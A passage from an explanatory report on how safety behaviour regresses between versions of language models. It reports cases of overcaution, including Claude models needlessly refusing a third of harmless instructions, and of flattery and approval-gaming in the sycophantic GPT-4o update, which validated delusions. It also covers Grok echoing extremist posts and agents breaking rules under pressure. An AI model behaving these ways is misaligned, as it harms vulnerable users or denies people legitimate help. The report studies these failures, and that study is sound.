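OpenAI's smaller model declined more broadly, with GPT-5.6 Luna less secure than GPT-5 mini on most of the 16 weakness types that the researchers examined closely and much less secure on at least four. OpenAI's flagship stayed about as secure over the same period, so testing only the flagship would have missed the decline.

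The researchers could sometimes see what had changed in the code. In one task, code from older models searched for a user's text literally, while code from the newest Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek flagships treated the text as a regular expression, which describes a pattern of characters. This added flexibility lets an attacker submit a pattern that takes an enormous amount of time to match.

Security also varied by programming language. Working programs that had to verify a digital signature were insecure 73% of the time in Go and 4% in Python, mainly because the usual Python library requires the programmer to choose an algorithm. C code was the least secure among the main languages for 27 of the 32 models, and in four model families its security improved the least between the first and newest versions. Companies that write mostly C may therefore have gained less from upgrading than the averages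 suggest.

With 100 samples per task, luck in any one answer matters little. The bigger limitation is that several weakness types have only one or two tasks each, so a "regression on integer overflow" could be a regression on one particular exercise. The researchers acknowledge this and treat these results as observations about the tasks. They also note that Cannavale and colleagues had earlier found the same regression on out-of-bounds memory reads in the newest proprietary models. But that study used the same benchmark, so it can't show that the problem extends to other tasks.

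### The broad trend toward safety

These results do not mean that language models are generally getting less safe. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) tested 72 models released between January 2024 and April 2026 and found that newer models tended to do better. The researchers told each model that it controlled a robot in a simulated patient room and gave it 270 harmful instructions, such as ignoring an emergency alarm. GPT-5.4 judged whether each response violated medical ethics, and the researchers checked 45 responses themselves.

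The average model committed a violation in 54.4% of cases. The rank correlation between violation rate and release date was −0.61, where −1 would mean that every newer model had a lower violation rate than every older one. The correlation was weaker among proprietary models alone (−0.40) and among open-weight models alone (−0.46).

The correlation across all models is stronger than the correlation within either the proprietary or the open-weight group, presumably because the mix of models changed over time as well as the models themselves. Proprietary models had a median violation rate of 23.7%, compared with 72.8% for open-weight ones, so the overall trend looks steeper if proprietary models make up more of the recent releases in the sample.

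An invented example shows how far this effect could go. Claude models averaged 13.5% in the study and Llama models 80.7%. Suppose that one Claude model and three Llama models come out in the first year, and three Claude models and one Llama model in the second, all at their family's average:

$$\frac{13.5 + 3 \times 80.7}{4} = 63.9\%, \qquad \frac{3 \times 13.5 + 80.7}{4} = 30.3\%.$$

The average violation rate halves without either family improving at all.

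In the real data, the mix of families can't be the whole explanation. Nakao and Takemoto fitted a model to 45 open-weight models that accounts for size and family,

$$v_i = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{size}_i + \beta_2\,\text{date}_i + u_{\text{family}(i)} + \varepsilon_i,$$

where v is the violation rate and u allows each family its own starting level. They found that a model released one standard deviation later had a violation rate about 13 points lower. So newer open-weight models really did tend to be safer than older ones of similar size.

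But β₂ is the same for every family in this model, so it measures the average improvement and can't show whether a particular family didn't improve or got worse. When the researchers looked at families separately, violations fell consistently over time for Claude and GPT, while the trend for Gemini and Qwen was weaker or fluctuated.

GPT's improvement in the robot study is compatible with its regression on ODCV-Bench because the two measure different things. The robot study tests whether a model will follow an openly harmful instruction, while ODCV-Bench tests whether it will break a rule that gets in the way of a legitimate instruction. OpenAI could have made its models better at refusing harmful instructions without making them better at keeping to such rules. The robot study also covers a much longer period, starting with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had a violation rate of 93.3%, so a setback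 between two recent versions would hardly affect the trend.

Some of the safer models also refused harmless instructions more often, and a hospital robot that refuses a reasonable request can cause harm. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5% of the harmless versions of the instructions and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 25.9%, both more than other Claude models. Among the seven Claude models, those with lower violation rates tended to refuse needlessly more often (a rank correlation of −0.89), and the seven Gemini models showed a similar pattern. There was no such relationship across all 72 models.

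### Direction and strength of the evidence

The ratings in the last column concern the change between versions on that particular test.

| Study | Versions | Slice | Direction | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | GPT-4o → GPT-5 | Self-harm and related prompts | Worse | Weak without paired results |
| Ford and colleagues | GPT-4o → GPT-5 | Images compared with text | Images worse, text slightly better | Moderate; large contrast, but different raters for each version |
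| Ford and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 3.5 → 4.5 | Both input types | Worse | Weak to moderate; stricter raters could explain part of it |
| Li and colleagues | Grok 4.1 → 4.20 | Agents under pressure | Worse | Strong for these 40 scenarios |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-5.1 → GPT-5.5 | Agents under pressure | Worse | Moderate; borderline after correction for nine comparisons |
| Li and colleagues | Seven other pairs | Agents under pressure | Five better, two worse | Weak for violation rates |
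| *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* | Gemma 2 → Gemma 3 | All categories together | Worse | Moderate; three seeds, supported by 400 plain requests |
| *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* | Gemma 1 → Gemma 4 | Misinformation | Worse, though safer overall | Weak; large variation between seeds |
| *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* | First → newest flagships | All weaknesses together | Better | Strong for these 119 tasks |
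| *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* | OpenAI and Google models | Memory and integer errors | Worse | Moderate; objective tests, but few tasks per weakness |
| Nakao and Takemoto | 72 models by release date | Harmful instructions to a robot | Better | Strong for the overall trend, weak for single families |

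## Failures that release tests did not measure

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The new version had looked good in offline evaluations and A/B tests, but none of OpenAI's release tests tracked flattery or excessive agreement. A category with no test has zero weight in the overall score, so the model can get much worse there without changing the score.

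### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

This behavior is usually called sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. So the affected slice was conversations where a good answer would disagree with the user or calm them down.

The update lasted less than a week:

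- **April 24 and 25 (Thursday and Friday):** OpenAI rolled out the update.
- **April 27:** After two days of monitoring, OpenAI decided that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage.
- **April 28:** OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.
- **April 29 and May 2:** OpenAI published two accounts of what had gone wrong.

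The first account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. The second described the training in more detail. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

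OpenAI called this an early assessment, and neither account includes an experiment that removes one change at a time. Fortune (2025) reported a rival explanation from a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator, who claimed to have extracted the system prompts from before and after the rollback and found differences that might explain the flattery. But OpenAI had edited the system prompt on Sunday night to reduce the flattery, so the prompts would have differed whatever the original cause was.

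### Why OpenAI released it anyway

OpenAI's safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, plus some high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. A sycophantic model can fail even when the user means no harm and asks for nothing forbidden. OpenAI used its tests for hallucination and deception mainly to track progress. Its research on emotional reliance and on models mirroring their users was not part of the release process.

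OpenAI judged the A/B tests by side-by-side preferences, usage patterns, and thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which were also the new reward signal in training. If training taught the model to win approval by agreeing with people, the failure would look like an improvement in a test that measured approval, and a larger test would only have made OpenAI more confident in that mistaken result.

OpenAI's expert testers, who tried the model by hand, came closest to catching the problem. Some said its behavior "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the positive test results than to their impressions. According to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, which summarizes a later New York Times account, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had also raised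 concerns, but the company overruled it after A/B tests showed that users kept coming back.

OpenAI knew sycophancy was a risk. It had already written in its Model Spec that the model should not be sycophantic, as Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who led the company's tests for dangerous capabilities, pointed out to Fortune. Writing as sjadler (2025) in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, Adler argued that OpenAI should have had a sycophancy test, but he also asked what such a test would have shown. A test that only checked for exaggerated praise might have missed a model that encouraged someone's reckless plan in measured language.

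### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch. The most important promise was to block a launch on the basis of rough measurements or testers' impressions, even when A/B results looked good. Under that rule, the April doubts could have stopped the release. (OpenAI has since adopted further blocking rules.)

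The company also planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and to let volunteers try some models in an "alpha" phase before launch. It hadn't announced the April update in advance because it expected the changes to be subtle. It said it would now announce even small updates and list their known limitations.

Willison (2025) called the first account "relatively thin" and compared the second to a good report on a service outage. The first omits the testers' doubts and the A/B results, so without the second, outsiders would have known that the model was sycophantic but not that OpenAI had received a warning.

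Neither account includes a sycophancy score for the old or new version. The evidence for a regression is OpenAI's own judgment and examples that users posted. This evidence shows that the model got worse, but not by how much.

### GPT-5 and the missing mental health tests

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, its standard tests included none for mental health or emotional reliance. OpenAI created both tests for an October 3 update and also ran them on the August version of GPT-5 Instant. The scores below come from OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), and the two means are calculated from them. Higher scores are better.

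| Category | August 15 version | October 3 version |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 0.273 | 0.926 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.507 | 0.976 |
| Plain mean of the eleven older categories | 0.810 | 0.864 |
| Plain mean of all thirteen categories | 0.746 | 0.878 |

The August model broke policy in almost three quarters of the mental health conversations and about half of those on emotional reliance. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) gives the example of a user who hasn't slept for two nights and says they are invincible and can drive around the clock. ChatGPT might respond with curiosity, which could reinforce the belief, instead of telling them to rest.

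Tests built from older models' failures favor the newer version, so they may overstate the improvement, but that is unlikely to account for all of the 65-point difference. OpenAI also estimated that the update reduced unsatisfactory responses in difficult real conversations by 65% for mental health and about 80% for emotional reliance.

These scores show that the August model had a serious weakness that the standard release tests didn't cover. They don't show whether the August model regressed from GPT-4o, the model it replaced, because GPT-4o isn't in any of the addendum's tables.

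In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), clinicians reviewed more than 1,800 responses and found fewer undesirable ones from the October version of GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. The reduction was 39% for mental health, 52% for self-harm and 42% for emotional reliance. The clinicians agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time, and OpenAI didn't publish a comparable result for the August version of GPT-5.

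It is tempting to fill that gap by combining the percentages. Let u be GPT-4o's rate of undesirable mental health responses. By the clinicians' count, the October model's rate was 0.61u. If that was also 65% below the August model's rate, then

$$\text{August rate} = \frac{0.61\,u}{0.35} \approx 1.74\,u,$$

which would make GPT-5 at launch much worse than GPT-4o. But in August, OpenAI had said that GPT-5 produced over 25% fewer "non-ideal" responses than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies, which puts the rate below 0.75u. The two results contradict each other because the percentages come from different conversations and different ways of judging them, so they can't be multiplied together.

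OpenAI's August claim is the only direct comparison of how GPT-5 and GPT-4o handled mental health conversations. It suggested an improvement, but the evidence is weak because OpenAI didn't describe the test behind it. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's results on self-harm suggested GPT-5 was worse, but that evidence was also weak. We therefore don't know whether GPT-5 handled mental health conversations worse than GPT-4o when it launched.

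The October update may also have caused a regression. On SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 factual questions, the model answered 52% with a made-up fact, up from 49%. Treating the two runs as independent samples gives a p-value of about 0.007, although rounding in the published figures makes this uncertain. The extremism score fell by less than a point. In tests with images, OpenAI recorded drops of half a point or less on illicit behavior and attack planning, which could easily be noise.

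OpenAI then added both new categories to its standard tests, which let it detect when the next Instant model, GPT-5.1, did worse on mental health.

The same August post identified conversation length as another gap. ChatGPT might correctly recommend a suicide hotline when someone first mentioned suicide, then give a dangerous answer many messages later. A test with short conversations can't detect this. OpenAI built a set of difficult long conversations and estimated that its latest models were over 95% reliable on them. Its later simulated mental health conversations address the same problem.

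### Grok in July 2025

In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok, which replies to posts on X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes xAI's explanation that a code update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 accidentally restored old instructions. The updated code ran before the model received a post, and it was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot. xAI blamed the instructions rather than the underlying model, so rerunning safety tests on the model alone would not have revealed the problem.

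xAI searched for the cause by removing parts of Grok's instructions and checking what changed. Willison (2025) reproduces the three passages xAI identified. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people, and the other two told it to match the tone of a post and reply like a human. Together, they could make Grok echo an extremist post. A test would probably have needed both the live instructions and hostile posts to expose the failure.

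Outsiders could check only part of this account. Willison noted that the sentence about political correctness wasn't in xAI's published history of system prompts. It could have come from old code outside the published prompt, but nobody outside the company could trace it. The Decoder, summarizing a New York Times investigation, places the episode within a series of deliberate changes that moved Grok's answers to the political right. It reports that on July 15 xAI restored an earlier prompt that again allowed "politically incorrect" answers. The two accounts disagree about how accidental the instructions were, but both attribute the episode to them.

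### Two cases from 2026

Two reports from April 2026 describe the same kind of testing failure, though neither involves harmful output. In one, Anthropic's account of the problems with Claude Code, the bug that discarded the model's earlier reasoning got past human and automated code review, several kinds of automated tests, and employees' own use of the product. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and an unrelated change to how the tool displayed reasoning hid it in most sessions that employees ran. Even after users complained, Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

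Anthropic promised to have more of its staff use exactly the same version as customers. It also said it would run a broad set of tests on each model whenever it changed the system prompt, and release riskier changes gradually.

The other case is stranger. In OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the company explains why its models had started to mention goblins so often. After GPT-5.1 launched, use of the word in ChatGPT rose by 175%. The habit was concentrated among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. Relative to the number of responses, that makes goblins about 78 times as common with the Nerdy personality as without it:

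$$\frac{66.7 / 2.5}{33.3 / 97.5} \approx 78.$$

OpenAI found that a reward designed for the Nerdy personality had favored answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. During training, mentions also rose by nearly the same proportion in answers produced without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and GPT-5.5 used the words even more than GPT-5.4 did.

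OpenAI learned of the mentions of goblins from users and employees, not from a failing test or an unusual training metric. The company could then search for the words. A harmful habit that spread the same way might have no such keyword and could go unnoticed for longer.

### How much case reports can show

A good case report can explain exactly how release tests missed a failure, which a falling score in a system card rarely does. Case reports can't show how often such failures happen, because nobody reports updates that went well or failures that went unnoticed. Most case reports also come from the company responsible, which decides how much to disclose.

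Failures come to light when people can see them and want to complain. CNN (2025) reported that OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update after users shared screenshots of its excessive praise, and Grok's remarks were public. Someone with a delusion may not complain about a chatbot that agrees with them. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a reprint of the New York Times investigation, describes enthusiastic emails that OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders received in March 2025. The senders wrote that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

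Those emails came a month before the April update, so the update can't have caused them, and reverting it may not have solved the underlying problem. The same investigation found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who were hospitalized and three who died, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*. These cases are serious evidence of possible harm, but they aren't tied to one version of the model and don't establish how many of the crises would have happened without ChatGPT.

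Live measurement doesn't easily catch these failures either, because the conversations where they occur are rare. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. If an A/B test gave a new version to 10,000 people for a week, about seven of them would show such signs. The model could fail all seven without visibly changing the average rating. Among the 500 million weekly users OpenAI reported in April 2025, the same percentage would be 350,000 people.

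## Experiments on why an update makes one category worse

The best way to explain a regression is to train the model again with one change left out, but developers rarely publish such experiments. OpenAI's accounts of the sycophantic GPT-4o update, for example, include none. Other researchers have run controlled experiments on open models, mostly small ones (7 to 9 billion parameters). They found that training on harmless data can erode safety, that reducing needless refusals can make a model more willing to answer harmful requests, and that retraining changes which cases a model gets wrong even if its accuracy stays the same.

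### Harmless training data can erode safety

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on three harmless tasks in a row: writing code, summarizing German text and answering science questions. They tried all six orders, with 5,000 examples per task, and then gave each model 240 harmful requests from the public HarmBench test. The attack success rate rose in every order, on average from 52.1% to 68.7% for Mistral and from 5.8% to 33.5% for Llama.

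With the same training examples, Llama's final rate ranged from 19.6% to 52.1% depending on the order of the datasets. Science questions raised the rate to only 10.4% when they came first, but the final rate averaged 47.7% in the two orders that put them last. A developer who tested each dataset separately could therefore badly underestimate the damage from using them together.

*Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) ranked harmless training examples by how much they seemed to weaken safety, then fine-tuned a model on the top 1,000. Attack success rose markedly for adult content, political campaigning, disinformation and phishing, but not significantly for physical harm or illegal activities. More than half of the top examples were point-by-point answers, and they were longer than average. The paper suggests that learning to write long, detailed answers may disrupt the habit of giving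 short refusals. All four affected categories involve asking the model to write something, which fits that explanation but doesn't confirm it. Ordinary training data would probably do less damage, since the study picked the worst examples.

An older study, *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2024), found a broader decline. Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B gave more harmful responses in all eleven categories after training on reasoning or medical data, and fraud and deception was among the three that worsened most. The damage was uneven in both studies, but they differ on which categories escaped it. Fraud is the closest to a shared weak spot, since phishing is a form of it.

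### How much replay restores

Replay means mixing old examples into new training so that the model doesn't forget what it learned from them. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado added 500 safety examples to each task's 5,000. Of these, 350 were harmful requests and 150 were harmless requests that looked suspicious.

The researchers compared two ways of learning from these examples. In supervised replay, the model trains on prewritten responses, which refuse the harmful requests and answer the harmless ones. In distillation, it learns to match the original model's output scores on the same examples. The training loss, which the model tries to minimize, is

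$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \beta\,L_{\text{supervised}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{distillation}},$$

where α and β are each 0 or 1, so there are four combinations. The table shows averages over three of the six task orders. "Needless refusals" is the share of 500 harmless but suspicious-looking prompts that the model refused. Lower is better in every column.

| Training | Mistral: attack success | Mistral: needless refusals | Llama: attack success | Llama: needless refusals |
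|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| Tasks only | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| Tasks and supervised replay | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| Tasks and distillation | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| Tasks and both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

Every form of replay prevented the average loss of safety on HarmBench, and the models still learned the three tasks about equally well. But supervised replay made Mistral refuse two thirds of the harmless prompts. Distillation caused far fewer of these refusals, but it also preserved the original model's faults, so Mistral still answered almost half of the harmful requests. Llama's original fault was refusing harmless prompts, and distillation preserved that too.

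Repeating one task order with three random seeds gave similar results, so random variation in training doesn't explain the main differences. But the researchers relied on automated judges and didn't have people check for errors. The main results also pool HarmBench's harm categories, so they don't show whether replay restored safety more fully in some categories than in others.

*DataShield*, a 2026 study, suggests that training on harmless data can make a model more willing to answer harmful requests even though it still recognizes them as harmful. After such training, Llama-3-8B's internal activity still clearly separated harmful prompts from harmless ones, but the model was more inclined to comply.

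### Fewer needless refusals, more harmful answers

Refusals of harmful and harmless requests may depend on the same underlying tendency. Imagine that a model gives every prompt a suspicion score and refuses if the score is above a threshold τ. If the scores in category k follow a normal distribution with mean μ_k and standard deviation 1, the refusal rate is

$$R_k = \Phi(\mu_k - \tau),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The invented numbers below show what happens if training raises the threshold from 1 to 1.5 to reduce needless refusals.

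| Type of request | Mean score | Refused before | Refused after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless but sensitive | 0 | 15.9% | 6.7% |
| Harmful, near the threshold | 2 | 84.1% | 69.1% |
| Harmful, far above the threshold | 3.5 | 99.4% | 97.7% |

Needless refusals fall by more than half, but the refusal rate for harmful requests near the threshold also falls, by 15 percentage points. The most suspicious category hardly changes, so a single adjustment can make one category worse without much affecting another.

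Real models partly fit this picture. Arditi and colleagues, whose 2024 work Ruellan and Benavides-Prado build on, found a single direction in the internal activity of 13 open models that controlled refusal. Removing it almost eliminated refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made the models refuse. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) pushed a model along several refusal-related directions at increasing strength. Refusals of harmful and harmless prompts rose together along every direction. The gap between the two rates was widest at intermediate strengths, so some settings separate harmful from harmless requests better than others. The researchers balanced the test so that both rates started at 50%, so the results can't show how large the trade-off is in normal use.

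A single direction doesn't explain every refusal. When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado removed the refusal direction from Llama, refusals fell by 71% after distillation but only 6% after supervised replay. After replay, the model must have been refusing in some way that the measured direction didn't capture.

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, a 2026 study, attributes needless refusals to wording that harmless and harmful requests share. A model that learns to refuse harmful requests may also learn to refuse whenever that wording appears. The researchers added harmless examples to the safety training to break this link. When those examples were less similar to the harmful data, the model refused more often, but attacks succeeded less often.

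Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also changed the mix of replay examples from 350 harmful and 150 harmless to 250 of each. They tested this on Mistral with two task orders:

| Task order | Needless refusals | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Science, German, code | 58.8% → 48.0% | 8.3% → 13.8% |
| German, code, science | 64.6% → 50.0% | 6.7% → 7.9% |

The drop in needless refusals is large, but the rise in harmful answers is less certain. There were 13 more harmful answers out of 240 in the first order and 3 more in the second, which chance could explain. The researchers also replaced 100 harmful examples with the 100 harmless ones, so either the removal or the addition could have made the model less cautious.

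Fixes that don't change the model's weights can have the same side effect. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) tested three of them on four Llama models, including rephrasing the prompt and steering the model's attention away from words that triggered refusals. All three made the models answer more of the harmless requests, but also more of the harmful ones. The increase in harmful answers was smaller for Llama 3.1 than for the older models.

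The best evidence that developers can avoid the trade-off is OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), which reports a controlled comparison between a model trained to refuse and one trained to give the most helpful answer it safely could. The second model was more helpful and at least as safe in all four harm categories. GPT-5's reasoning model also did better than the older o3 in every category, but those two models differed in many other ways. The four categories were broad (illicit, erotic, hateful and sensitive content), and more than half of the safety prompts fell in the illicit category, so a loss in a narrower category could have gone unnoticed.

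OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant with fewer unnecessary refusals and a lower sexual content score, which is consistent with a shifted threshold. But harmless training can produce the same pattern. When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado trained Llama only on the three tasks, its unnecessary refusals fell from 72.4% to 11.1%, though nothing in that training was meant to reduce refusals. To tell the two explanations apart, OpenAI would have to retrain GPT-5.3 Instant without the changes that reduced refusals.

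### Retraining changes which cases fail

A new model can also make different mistakes for no deeper reason than that someone trained it again. The standard measure of this is the negative flip rate:

$$\text{NFR} = \frac{\text{cases right before and wrong now}}{\text{all cases}}.$$

Suppose two versions of a model each handle 900 of 1,000 safety prompts correctly. The new version fails 50 prompts that the old one handled correctly, a negative flip rate of 5%, and correctly handles 50 that the old one failed. If these flips landed at random across ten categories of 100 prompts, the worst category would typically lose about five percentage points, even though the new version is no worse overall.

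*Positive-Congruent Training*, which Amazon researchers presented in 2021, shows that small changes can cause regressions. Two image classifiers with the same design and training data, but different random starting weights, were both 78.3% accurate yet disagreed on 10.4% of the images. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) reports that even the slightest changes in training cause negative flips in text classifiers, where the new model gets wrong an input that the old one got right.

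The Amazon team reduced the flips by penalizing the new model for departing from the old one, especially where the old one was right:

$$L = L_{\text{accuracy}} + \lambda \sum_i \left[\alpha + \beta\,\mathbf{1}(\text{old model right on } i)\right] D_i.$$

D_i measures how far apart the two models' outputs are on example i, and the indicator **1** equals 1 if the old model was right and 0 otherwise. The extra weight β matters because copying the old model everywhere would also copy its mistakes. In a test where both models had the same design, the negative flip rate fell from 6.44% to 2.35%, while the error rate rose only from 30.29% to 30.47%. Averaging the outputs of many models reduced the negative flip rate further, to 1.70%, but required about 15 times as many parameters.

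*MUSCLE*, published by Apple researchers in 2024, extended the idea to language models. Companies often adapt a general model to a task by training an adapter, a small set of extra weights, and have to retrain it whenever the general model changes. The Apple researchers trained a special adapter for the new model, which learned from ordinary adapted versions of both the old and new models. For each token (a word or part of a word), its loss is

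$$\ell_i = m_i\,\mathrm{KL}(\text{old}_i \,\|\, \text{adapter}_i) + (1-m_i)\,\mathrm{KL}(\text{new}_i \,\|\, \text{adapter}_i),$$

where KL measures the difference between two sets of predicted probabilities. If the adapter predicts the wrong token, m_i is 1 and it learns from the old model. Otherwise m_i is 0 and it learns from the new one.

The ordinary update from Llama 1 to Llama 2 hardly changed accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of language understanding (72.7% to 72.9%), but 10.27% of the answers went from right to wrong. *MUSCLE* cut that to 6.10%, a reduction of about 41%. It also raised accuracy to 79.5%, and a model that makes fewer mistakes has fewer chances to produce negative flips. *Positive-Congruent Training* corrects for this by dividing the rate by what it would be if the two models made mistakes independently:

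$$\text{relative NFR} = \frac{\text{NFR}}{(1-e_{\text{old}})\,e_{\text{new}}},$$

where e is the error rate. By this measure, *MUSCLE*'s improvement on HellaSwag is about 21%, so roughly half of the headline reduction came from better accuracy. The method also helped much less when the new model was far better than the old one. On grade-school math, it lowered accuracy from 30.0% to 27.0% for an update from a very weak model.

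Researchers have since tried several other approaches:

- **Blending weights:** *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) combines the old and new models' weights, with the aim of keeping the new model's accuracy and fewer of its new mistakes.
- **Protecting robustness:** *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) also counts attacks that the old model withstood and the new one doesn't.
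- **Keeping a margin:** *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) tries to stop an image classifier's correct answers from becoming close calls, which a small change could tip the wrong way.
- **Limiting lost answers:** For *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026), researchers taught a model to decline unanswerable questions about images while limiting how many correct answers it gave up.

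Another option is to keep the old model running and send it the requests that the new one is most likely to get wrong. Sheng and Lu tried this with 10% of requests, but no single warning sign worked for every task and update. For one update of Gemma, the new model's confidence identified none of the negative flips on a coding test, while a comparison of the two versions identified 29.4%. Of the three examples they highlighted, only this one showed a clear net gain, of about three problems out of 164. In the others, the old model's own mistakes largely cancelled out the benefit.

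Most of this work measures whether answers are correct, not whether they are harmful. A safety version would count refusing a harmful request as correct. The distillation experiment on Mistral shows the main risk, which is that if the old model often gave harmful answers, training the new one to resemble it will preserve many of them. The Amazon method partly avoids this by giving extra weight to cases the old model got right, but on safety prompts a grader would first have to identify those cases.

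### From small open models to commercial updates

The loss of safety after harmless training doesn't seem to disappear in somewhat larger models. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports fine-tuning the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 on ordinary instructions. Both became substantially more harmful, and the larger model ended with a slightly higher harmfulness score (0.224 versus 0.204, a difference within the margin of error). The type of model may matter more than its size. In Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiment, the success rate of attacks on Gemma 2 9B rose from 2.1% to an average of 8.5%, a much smaller increase than Llama's.

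The numbers probably don't apply to commercial models, because their developers usually include safety training in an update. The experiments that trained on tasks alone show what can go wrong without safety training, and the replay experiments are closer to commercial practice. But the replay experiments used a fixed set of 500 examples and changed only a small set of added weights, whereas a commercial developer can retrain the whole model and repeat the safety training until the scores recover.

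Churn is the easiest of the three effects to confirm in commercial models, since outsiders can compare snapshots without knowing how the developer trained them. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) reports tests of three 2024 snapshots of GPT-4o and three 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3. Performance on individual requirements, such as mentioning customer support, got worse in 22.9% of the comparisons. Drops of more than 20% were almost twice as common for requirements the prompt didn't state. The study didn't measure safety, but it suggests that a company should be especially careful about any safety behavior it relies on but doesn't ask for in the prompt.

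Results from one model family are a poor guide to which category will get worse in another. Cacioli found a correlation of only 0.11 between the questions that changed in an update of Llama and those that changed in an update of Qwen. Llama got worse at physics, while Qwen got better at physics but worse at law. Qwen's decline in law is less certain, because the number of questions on which it reliably got worse could be due to chance.

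## Telling a real regression from noise or a changed test

A category score can fall because the new model is worse, because of chance on a small set of prompts, or because the developer changed the test between measurements. Standard statistics can account for chance, but a changed test is harder to spot from outside because developers rarely publish the prompts or the grader's instructions.

### McNemar's test

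McNemar's test uses only the prompts whose outcome changed. Prompts that both versions pass, or both fail, tell us nothing about which version is safer. Let b be the number of negative flips and c the number of positive flips. If the two versions are equally safe, each flip is like the toss of a fair coin, and the exact p-value is the probability that b + c tosses would split at least this unevenly:

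$$p = \min\left(1,\; 2\sum_{k=\max(b,c)}^{b+c} \binom{b+c}{k}\,\frac{1}{2^{\,b+c}}\right).$$

Nine negative flips and one positive flip give a p-value of 0.02, while nine and three give 0.15. The p-value depends only on the number of flips in each direction, not on the number of prompts in the test.

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, use a one-sided version of the paired test to check whether compressing a model has damaged it. They point out that treating the two scores as independent samples, a common shortcut, would overstate the uncertainty by a factor of about 2.2 for a typical compressed model. With the paired test, they showed that one compressed version of Llama 3.1 had got worse (p ≈ 0.00002), even though its accuracy fell by only 0.79 points over about 25,000 questions.

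Kübler and colleagues also measured how often outcomes flip when the model hasn't changed. At temperature zero, the model should in theory give the same answer every time, but running it again, or on different hardware or software, flipped 1.3% to 2.8% of the results because tiny rounding errors add up. At temperature 0.3, about 20% of outcomes on one large test flipped from run to run.

A high flip rate indicates a regression only if more answers flip from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Two compressed versions of Llama 3.1 flipped 8.7% and 9.0% of the answers, but only the second was less accurate than the original.

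### How small a category can be

OpenAI names the exact paired McNemar test in its May 2026 card for GPT-5.5 Instant, but doesn't publish the number of conversations in each category. The extremism scores suggest that category has 53. The April, May and August cards contain only five values for it (0.906, 0.925, 0.943, 0.981 and 1.000), which fit 48, 49, 50, 52 and 53 correct answers out of 53. No smaller set would produce all five. A multiple of 53 would also fit, and one score in the March card (0.979) doesn't fit 53, so the set may have been different then.

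If the category does have 53 conversations, the May fall from 1.000 for GPT-5.3 Instant to 0.943 for GPT-5.5 Instant is three failures. All three must be negative flips, since the older model passed everything. The p-value is

$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^3 = 0.25,$$

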